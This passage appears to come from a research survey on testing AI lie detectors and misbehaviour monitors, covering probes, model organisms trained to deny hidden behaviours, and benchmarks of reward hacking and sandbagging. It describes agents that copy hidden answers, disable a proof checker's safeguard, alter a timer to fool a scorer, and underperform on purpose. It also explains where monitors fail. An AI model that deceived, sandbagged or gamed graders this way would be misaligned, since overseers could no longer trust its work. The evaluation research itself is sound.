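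Another approach is to train a known belief into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others showing that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially when the claim is implausible, so testers still have to check what the model believes. Training a model to lie may produce only a reflex, and training it to hide its lies removes the evidence that it knows the truth. A more promising option is a belief that affects the model's behaviour even while the model denies it, such as the belief about the user's gender in the model organism described earlier.

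Researchers could instead study deception in more natural settings, where agents act as well as answer questions. An action that contradicts what an agent says is better evidence of its belief than two conflicting statements. But behaviour in these settings has more possible explanations than behaviour in a simple test, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all.

The remaining option is to hope that detectors developed on simple lies will also work on complex ones. Though Smith and colleagues don't claim that this will fail, they object that nobody could show it works without confidently labelled examples of complex lies, and that a company would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

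They also propose a test that needs no label for any single statement. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector helps. The detector could help by recognising a player's role rather than lies, so it would have to work across several different games. The win rate doesn't measure what share of lies the detector misses.

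How much these objections matter depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among many for finding bad behaviour, and showing that a model behaves badly may be enough to test this. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". To test the strong hope, researchers have to establish what the model believes.

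### Testing lie detectors against verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. Many organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable reports about itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. An organism built on Llama may therefore deny a trained behaviour by mistake rather than lie about it.

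Cooney and colleagues therefore built two sets of tests. In the first, they prompted 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and paired each with one prompt that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying. The 64 lying prompts covered motives such as pressure, role-play and direct orders, and half also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. They concede that some role-play prompts may have changed the model's belief, so they use these tests mainly to compare detectors.

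The second set consists of 13 model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They left out one combination of behaviour and model because it didn't lie consistently. Some organisms, for example, fabricate citations in answers about AI safety, and others deliberately give wrong answers to maths questions in English. They made each organism by writing instructions that describe the behaviour, collecting the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under those instructions, and having GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then trained the base model on the results with the instructions removed. The organisms discuss the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

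To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the organisms on written reasoning, so the organisms might have learned to write such reasoning without holding the belief. They also asked questions that differed from the training data and made the belief relevant without mentioning it. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming in their answers to 94% of new maths questions. An earlier organism of the same kind, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. These percentages don't measure how many labels are correct, because a model could answer many of the questions properly without using the belief.

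The team compared four detectors. The first, the language-model judge described earlier, reads the reasoning and the answer. The second, the deception probe whose threshold they had corrected, was trained on statements made under honest or deceptive instructions. The third is the classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions. The fourth is their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes or no when it is asked whether its last message was a lie. Its training examples included models that lied and then confessed or denied it, so the probe couldn't rely on the answer alone. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

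| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the organisms, the deception probe and the unrelated questions did no better, or barely better, than chance. Part of the deception probe's drop comes from its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The probe's AUROC was still 0.75, but that threshold was wrong for these models.

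To test whether training or the type of lie had caused the drop, they also gave an untrained Qwen model the instructions for the gender organisms. The deception probe and the unrelated questions again scored close to 0.5, so they fail on this type of lie even when the model hasn't been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its drop came from training the behaviour into the model.

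On the prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's trend may partly reflect whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which answer without a separate chain of thought, and at least 0.74 on every other model in the analysis. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained lies, because all 13 organisms are based on two closely related models of the same size.

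### The circularity of proving a hidden belief

The judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors, but it had an advantage because it read the reasoning in which Cooney and colleagues had found the model's belief for every lie in the test. The judge would have missed a lie that left no trace there, but that lie would also have failed verification and been excluded from the test. This is the shared-misses case from the first table. The result shows that the judge can usually recognise a lie when the model writes down what it believes, but it provides almost no evidence about lies where the model does not.

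Using a different verification method wouldn't remove the problem. To label a statement as a lie, testers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that at least one method can expose. Cooney and colleagues add that a lie exposed by one method may also be easier for other methods to detect, though nobody has measured by how much. If so, the probes' scores are too high as well. This selection can't explain why the probes did so badly, so their low scores are more informative than the judge's high one. Mistaken labels could explain part of it, because a probe that correctly identifies a sincere falsehood is marked wrong if the statement was mislabeled as a lie.

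Testers can reduce the circularity by verifying the belief in one situation and testing the detector in another. The gender organism's choice of French word endings is evidence of its belief, but the translation isn't included in the detector's input when the later denial is tested. This approach assumes that the belief persists between the two conversations, which the experiment with Gemini and Qwen calls into question. Cooney and colleagues recommend checking the belief in several contexts and taking care that the check doesn't create it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its belief, but supplying part of the answer may.

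### Identical sentences with different labels

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) assumes that beliefs persist in this way. It counts a statement as a model's belief if the model asserts it consistently when under no pressure to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all produced by the four models under test. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions score near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold allows 1% false alarms on ordinary answers.

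Some of the labels are doubtful. One dataset uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous science and counts a response as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the context suggests harm. If the answer key is wrong, a model that switches from the key's answer to the true one is labeled as lying. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals review the dataset's Llama responses, and it disputed 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If it was always right, a perfect detector scored against these labels would have a sensitivity of 66%, a false alarm rate of 13%, and a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, so the highest achievable score is uncertain.

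Another Liars' Bench dataset contains lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. Among the Llama responses, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so the reply alone doesn't show whether the model knew. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a language-model judge was the strongest detector on the benchmark but could not detect the lies in this dataset.

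A detector can still appear to work on the full dataset. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while many honest answers are not, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any information about what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their own detectors benefited from this. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and scored replies along the difference between the two averages. Adding characters who falsely deny knowledge improved the score on the full dataset. But among identically worded replies, their three main versions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen and were borderline on Gemma, while one version did better than random on Mistral.

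They then built a direction to represent knowledge instead of dishonesty by comparing the model's activations on questions it could answer with its activations on questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. Comparing identically worded denials is a fairer test than using the full dataset because wording can't distinguish the lies, although the lies and the honest denials still answer different questions. The direction depends on the dataset's own format and denial sentence, so it may not work on other lies about knowledge.

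### Separating truth from obedience, likelihood and role

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the dispute over role-play by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role as a helpful assistant, even if the model is playing a character who would believe it. Their reason is practical, since a user who reads a false claim may come to harm whatever the model's reason for making it.

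They gave three models 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with reality, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once in a role and once as an ordinary assistant, for 8,916 answers in all. An author checked that every answer fitted its role and that the factual labels were right. They then tested eight existing probes and an adapted version of one of them.

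Most of the probes did well at first, but in this version of the test, every false answer followed a role prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. (The trivia lies used by Cooney and colleagues allow a similar shortcut, because their honest and lying answers also follow different prompts.) Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both true and false answers after the same role prompt and ran the probes again.

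They also built three tests to find out what the probes were responding to. In each test, a feature that normally correlates with truth correlates with falsehood instead.

- Likelihood: a model normally finds true answers more probable than false ones. Here it first sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The false answer agrees with her belief.
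- Compliance: the instructions require square brackets around the answer to 7 + 6. The false answer is "[11]", which obeys them, and the true one is "(13)", which doesn't.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe usually rates false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
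|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format (adapted) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
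| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. On compliance, all but one scored below chance, which suggests they respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. The exception used the question "Are you being deceptive?" and scored close to 0 on persona belief, so it didn't isolate truth either.

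The new probe is linear and was trained on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, for example by putting "always answer with No" before a question whose answer was yes. They labelled the correct answer honest even though it disobeyed the instruction, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would have got these examples wrong during training.

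The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove those shortcuts. Its score of 0.98 under a shared role prompt is better evidence, since the probe had never seen the roles. But there too, the false answer is more likely than the true one and follows the instructions, so training had prepared the probe for some of the difficulty. Across all three models, the probe's average over the 15 roles never fell below 0.90.

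Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored nearly 1 on all three special tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role prompt, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score.

These scores also depend on the definition of a lie. If lying meant contradicting the character's beliefs, the flat-earther would lie by saying the Earth is round, and every label under the shared role prompt would flip. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama would rise from 0.33 to 0.67, and the new probe's would fall from 0.98 to 0.02. A published score for a lie detector therefore means little without the definition used to assign the labels.

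### Evidence that the transcript doesn't contain

For some failures, the label doesn't depend on belief, but the transcript still may not be enough to settle it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The agents had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same entity. One agent built a program to do this from the data it had received. Another found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them into the required format. Both got full marks because the grader checked only the final file, which didn't record how the agent produced it.

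A full transcript would show the download, but someone would still have to judge what the downloaded files were. Transcripts also leave out events on the machine that the agent didn't see, such as which files reached the grader and how it computed the score. In a theorem-proving task, an agent tried to edit stored build files and gave up, then switched off one of the proof checker's safeguards in the files it submitted. The edit to the build files never reached the grader, but the disabled safeguard produced the full mark. Both actions are in the record of the run, so a reader without the grader's inputs could attribute the mark to the wrong one.

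BenchShield, built by Zheng and colleagues, records these events from the machine that hosts the test. It distinguishes a task with a loophole from a run in which the agent used it, and did so correctly 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. The size of the gap is uncertain because they tested their own system and overall accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Of the 456 runs that people labelled for the project, 69% contained reward hacking. If the comparison used the same proportion and asked only whether the agent had cheated, a detector that always answered yes would have scored 69%. The transcript detector may therefore have been weak, and a better one might narrow the gap.

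When the evidence is insufficient, BenchShield returns "Inconclusive". Most test sets have no such label. Dropping inconclusive runs removes hard cases, and counting them as harmless recreates the errors in the first table. Testers could instead report the range of sensitivities possible given the uncertainty about these runs. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 confirmed failures and 6 of 30 inconclusive runs. If only the 24 unflagged inconclusive runs were also failures, its sensitivity would be 80 / 124, or 65%. If only the 6 flagged ones were, it would be 86 / 106, or 81%.

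## Whether detectors tuned on obvious failures catch subtle ones

Obvious failures are easy to produce and label, so developers have good reason to train detectors on them. They hope for what researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a detector that has learned to recognise obvious cheating also recognises subtle cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same hope for AI agents trained to do research, where good performance on tasks people can grade reliably might carry over to tasks they can't. If it carried over predictably, nobody would have to grade the harder tasks, but researchers have to evaluate the agent on those tasks to find out whether it does.

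Detector developers face a milder version of this problem, because testing usually requires fewer labelled cases than training. Two hundred verified subtle failures may be too few to fine-tune a monitor, but they are enough to measure its sensitivity to within about 7 percentage points.

### Telling apart the causes of a drop

Testers can check for transfer by tuning a detector on failures at one level of subtlety and testing it on failures at another level that they left out of the tuning data. They also need the detector's results from before tuning, since a detector that now misses 40% of subtle failures has got worse if it used to miss 30%. They have to report misses and false alarms together, because tuning can change how readily the detector flags anything.

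A detector can miss more of the held-out failures for three reasons. Its threshold may be set wrong, the evidence may be weaker, or the failures may differ in kind from those in the training data, so that the detector relies on the wrong signals.

AUROC helps identify a threshold problem. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a detector with a threshold of 2.33 caught 75% of obvious failures and 9% of subtle ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.98 on the obvious failures to 0.76 on the subtle ones. Suppose instead that the failures stay obvious but tuning has the same effect as raising the threshold to 4.33. Sensitivity again falls to 9%, but the AUROC is still 0.98, and lowering the threshold back to 2.33 restores the original sensitivity and false positive rate.

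Fainter evidence and a different kind of failure both lower AUROC. To tell them apart, testers can train a second detector on some of the subtle cases and test it on the rest. If it does well, the evidence was available and the original detector was detecting something else. If it also does badly, the evidence is probably too faint for that type of detector. This check can mislead when the subtle cases share an artefact.

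### The order of difficulty in AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench (January 2026) partly to run such a test. They divided its 3,010 cases, half of them harmless, into three categories that they expected to be increasingly hard to detect:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), in which a misleading cue draws a model away from the correct answer.
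- Specification gaming (876 cases), in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged. To provoke it, they added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a bonus for finishing today or a notice that the system would trust the model's own report of its test results.

The 22 language models tested as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, had miss rates ranging from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54), so differences in threshold probably explain some of the variation between monitors.

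The intended order of difficulty did not fully hold. Across monitors, miss rates were highest for sycophancy, lower for gaming, and lowest for the explicit violations. The table gives miss and false alarm rates, in percent, for four monitors that answered only yes or no.

| Monitor | Violations: missed / false alarms | Sycophancy: missed / false alarms | Gaming: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
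| GPT-4o-mini | 49 / 29 | 29 / 25 | 18 / 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 / 47 | 33 / 21 | 10 / 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 / 40 | 24 / 18 | 21 / 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 / 52 | 49 / 14 | 38 / 47 |

These monitors caught most of the gaming, but they also flagged about half of the harmless answers in that category, which makes their catch rate less impressive. Their balanced accuracy averages 0.70 on violations, 0.73 on sycophancy and 0.62 on gaming. By this measure, gaming is the hardest category, as Yang and colleagues intended, and sycophancy is no harder than explicit violations. The monitors missed a lot of sycophancy largely because they rarely flagged anything in that category.

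Changing the prompt mostly lowered the monitors' threshold for flagging a failure. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence, misses on explicit violations fell but false alarms rose sharply. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because a misleading cue can influence a whole answer without leaving one passage to quote. Adding labelled examples to the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's overall miss rate from 36% to 18% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 48%, so its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Qwen3-14B was an exception, since its false alarm rate fell from 39% to 29% with no extra misses.

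### Fine-tuning on known misbehaviour

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues assembled 153,581 training cases of misbehaviour that is relatively easy to construct, along with harmless cases. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different parts of this collection. Training on unsafe code cut the model's miss rate on unsafe code from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03, but raised its miss rate on gaming in code to 0.86. Gaming was absent from the training data, and after training on the full collection the model's miss rate on it was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the untuned model.

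Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains are largely confined to similar misbehaviour. Those miss rates don't show whether the monitor became worse at recognising gaming or just stopped flagging it. The researchers repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B and published both error rates, which are enough to calculate balanced accuracy. The table covers the untuned model and four of the six training sets.

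| Tuned on | Gaming in code: missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Gaming in question answering: missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 47% | 0.55 | 37% | 13% | 0.75 |
| Unsafe code | 90% | 1% | 0.55 | 56% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Unsafe answers | 44% | 19% | 0.68 | 35% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Sycophantic answers | 15% | 79% | 0.53 | 12% | 21% | 0.83 |
| Full collection | 78% | 1% | 0.61 | 42% | 1% | 0.79 |

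Training the monitor on unsafe code more than doubled its misses on gaming in code and nearly eliminated false alarms, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.55. Before tuning, the monitor flagged about half of everything, so it had little skill. It flagged gaming only 1.2 times as often as harmless code, compared with about ten times after tuning. Much of the increase in misses therefore looks like the effect of a stricter threshold. To confirm this, testers would need the probability the monitor assigned to each verdict, but the monitors in this experiment answered only yes or no.

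The table also shows some successful transfer. Training on unsafe answers, the most explicit kind of misbehaviour, improved detection of gaming in question answering. False alarms fell from 13% to 2%, and misses fell by two points, which could be chance. On gaming in code, false alarms fell from 47% to 19% with almost no change in misses. The monitor may only have learned what harmless answers look like, but operators would still benefit, because fewer false alarms would let them lower the threshold.

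Training on sycophantic answers also helped with gaming in question answering, where misses fell from 37% to 12% and false alarms rose by only eight points. But in code, the same monitor flagged 79% of harmless cases. How well training carried over seems to depend on the type of task as well as on how explicit the misbehaviour was. It also depends on the model, since in the 4B version, training on sycophantic answers produced false alarm rates of 64% to 93% across the test categories.

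### Coding hacks that monitors notice and excuse

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) compares types of reward hack without tuning a detector. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding transcripts, of which 268 contain reward hacks, covering 54 types, and 249 are harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to make the harmless runs hard to recognise as harmless. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81%.

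Models were much better at naming the type of hack when it was mechanical, such as editing a test or writing code that works only for particular test cases, than when it depended on context, such as style manipulation, where an agent floods its code with comments to impress a grader. They scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 on mechanical hacks and 0 to 0.4 on contextual ones, while people did well on both. The models' scores cover only hacks they had already detected, so they measure how well a model understood a hack, not how often it missed one.

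Deshpande and colleagues also compared judging transcripts one at a time with judging them in groups. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. This rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for harmless runs, not sensitivity. On the full set of transcripts, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught 35% of them.

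A badly placed threshold can push a detector's score below chance. This may explain Claude Opus 4.5's score, because on single transcripts it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. It also improved the most in groups of ten, by 34 points. Seeing honest runs beside a hacked one may have lowered its threshold for flagging, and may also have given it new evidence, as paired runs did in Xu's leak tests. Publishing misses and false alarms separately for each group size would help show which effect was larger. Claude also did poorly on transcripts it had written itself, much as GLM-5.2 came last at finding the hacks it had planted in HackBench.

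The models named hacks more accurately when 90% of the transcripts in a group were harmless than when 25% were. This is encouraging for deployments where hacks are rare, but less so for a training run in which most attempts have converged on the same hack, since the monitor would then have few honest runs for comparison. It is also unclear how much comparing transcripts in a group helps, because the paper gives inconsistent scores for naming hacks in single transcripts, with 61% for GPT-5.2 in one place and 35% to 41% for all models in another.

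To find out why monitors missed hacks, Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each model. Some monitors identified the relevant behaviour but didn't count it as a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut. Others classified a deliberately degraded solution as poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more specific prompt. The monitors found the evidence in these cases but applied a narrower definition of a hack, so fainter evidence doesn't explain the misses, and a lower threshold might not help much either.

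### Natural and prompted misbehaviour in MALT

MALT contains both natural and prompted misbehaviour, so it looks suitable for testing whether detectors that work on prompted failures also work on natural ones. METR reports the following results for its best monitors.

| Behaviour | Source of most examples | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Natural | 0.96 | 87% |
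| Sandbagging | Prompted | 0.91 | 78% |

The monitors did better on the natural examples, even though METR describes the prompted ones as often obvious. This is probably because the two groups contain different behaviour. Some sandbagging appears only in the agent's reasoning, whereas attempts at reward hacking normally appear in its code. Hiding the reasoning therefore made little difference to how well the monitors detected reward hacking, although METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning to compare.

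A proper transfer test would need many natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour. MALT lacks natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and when METR told models to reward hack, the models did not do so reliably.

METR varied how clearly the agents' reasoning was written by having a language model make it shorter, vaguer, multilingual or full of digressions. The monitors did about as well as before. But the intention could still be readable after this rewriting, as in a sample from the instructions for making reasoning vaguer, which contained the words "definitely should sabotage real thing". The result therefore shows that monitors perform about as well on untidy writing, but not that they can find hidden intentions.

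Monitors also missed some blatant failures. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true running time, and described the trick in a code comment. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and called the agent's work valid optimisation. If a monitor misses failures this plain, testers can't assume that it misses subtle ones because they are subtle.

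METR's monitors also rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, so an operator who lowered the threshold from 7 to 3 would flag almost the same runs. A badly placed threshold is easy to correct only if the detector gives a usable range of scores.

### One deception probe or several

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. They started with the type of deception probe that did badly on trained lies in the tests by Cooney and colleagues. This type is trained on simple facts under honest or deceptive instructions. They tested it with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of more complicated deception.

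The AUROC was 0.984 on a set with explicit instructions to lie and 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. The average was 0.689. Moving the threshold can't raise these low scores.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, including pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. The best all-round probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the set that involved pressure. On a sandbagging set, a concealment probe raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657.

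The average of 0.797 is an upper bound, because each probe was chosen by its results on the same test data. To check how stable these choices were, each set was divided in half, and the best probe on one half was tested on the other. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. The rankings are therefore partly stable, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception the operator wants to catch.

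A more practical test used 16 artificial datasets, each with one known kind of deception. The probe trained for that kind beat the general probe on 12 of them and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, though not consistently.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each original set and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. This suggests that the activations contained plenty of evidence and that the general probe was detecting the wrong pattern. But the new probes may be detecting differences between prompts instead of deception, the shortcut that von Klinski and colleagues had to rule out.

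In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe for outright lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. This fits von Klinski and colleagues' finding that most lie detectors respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions.

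More training data of the same simple kind is unlikely to help. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The result was similar on Llama 3.3 70B.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them most and choose probes to match. But an organisation can only choose probes for deception it has thought of. Using several probes also adds false alarms. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, five probes with independent errors would each need a rate of about 0.2%. For failures as obvious as those in the earlier example, this would lower each probe's sensitivity from 75% to 55%. An organisation might not need all 16 probes, however, because they fell into only four groups, each with similar patterns of scores.

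### From comparing numbers to finding malicious commands

Researchers from Anthropic and the MATS research programme had a clearer success in a stress test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, a task that has almost nothing in common with comparing numbers.

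The method gives the model a question, such as whether some commands are suspicious, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe compares the activations for the two answers and estimates which is correct. It can learn to do this from questions that compare numbers, so it may not need any examples of malicious commands. This should work only if the model can already distinguish malicious commands from harmless ones.

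The probe's AUROC on the commands was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 with the 8B version. Another method, trained without labels on an equal mix of safe and malicious commands, reached 0.75 on the 8B model. The 8B model's activations therefore contained evidence that the probe did not use, so at least part of the poor result was due to the probe.

The easy training data had a further advantage. In practice, nearly all the commands available for training would be safe. When Canavan and colleagues made 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training commands safe, no method that used those commands scored above 0.75. The number-comparison probe didn't use them, so it was unaffected.

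The same study also found serious failures. In one test, methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In these tests, the methods had picked up a feature that was more prominent in the model's activations than the evidence for the right answer, though that evidence had not become fainter.

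Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique they tried is reliable, including those that combine labelled easy data with unlabelled hard data. They also warn that a bad method may go unnoticed where nobody can label the real cases.

A probe that transfers to subtle failures on one model may not do so on another. Natarajan and colleagues note that the original deception probe, trained on simple facts, reached AUROCs above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In their own tests on Gemma 2 9B, the same type of probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to chance. A developer who switches models therefore has to retest the probe on subtle cases, even if it passed on the old model.

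## Measuring detection when failures are rare

Retesting a detector on subtle failures requires new examples, which are scarce when the failures are rare. With only a few examples, any estimate of the detector's sensitivity is very uncertain. Testers can search real use for more failures or alter a model so that it fails more often, but the failures they get either way may not be typical.

### What a few examples can prove

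Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 failures, a measured sensitivity of 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, contains every true sensitivity $s$ that is reasonably consistent with the measured share $\hat{s}$ of $n$ cases:

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured detection rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. If a detector catches 18 of 20 failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so it may miss as few as 3% of failures or as many as 30%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%.

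Small tests are also poor at ranking detectors. Suppose another detector catches 15 of the same 20 failures. The two detectors disagree on five failures, and the first caught four of those. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time.

If a detector catches 59 failures without a miss, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. At a sensitivity of exactly 95%, the chance of catching $n$ failures in a row is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, and at any lower sensitivity the chance is smaller. The table lists the number of failures needed for other sensitivity targets and the average number of runs needed to collect them if one run in 10,000 fails.

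| Sensitivity to be shown with 95% confidence | Catches needed without a miss | Average number of runs | Chance that a detector with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 290,000 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 590,000 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 2,990,000 | 5% |

The last column shows that even a good detector would often fail the test by bad luck. Allowing one miss makes this less likely. The test then needs 93 cases to show 95% sensitivity, and a detector with 99% sensitivity passes 76% of the time. Testers have to decide in advance whether to allow a miss, because adding 34 cases only after seeing one would give a poor detector another chance to pass.

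A small number of cases is enough to show that a detector is bad. Gao's probe caught none of 38 attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, so its sensitivity at that threshold is very probably below 8%.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If a detector raises none on $n$ harmless cases, the highest plausible false alarm rate $f$ satisfies $(1-f)^n = 0.05$, which gives $f \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases means the rate is probably below 0.1%. In the earlier base-rate example, the rate had to be about 0.009% for half the flags to be real. Showing that would take about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

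These figures all require independent cases. Suppose testers collect 60 failures by running six prompts ten times each, and the detector's results on two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 failures then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, since $60 / (1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 11$. Even if the detector caught all 60, testers could conclude only that its sensitivity is above 76%.

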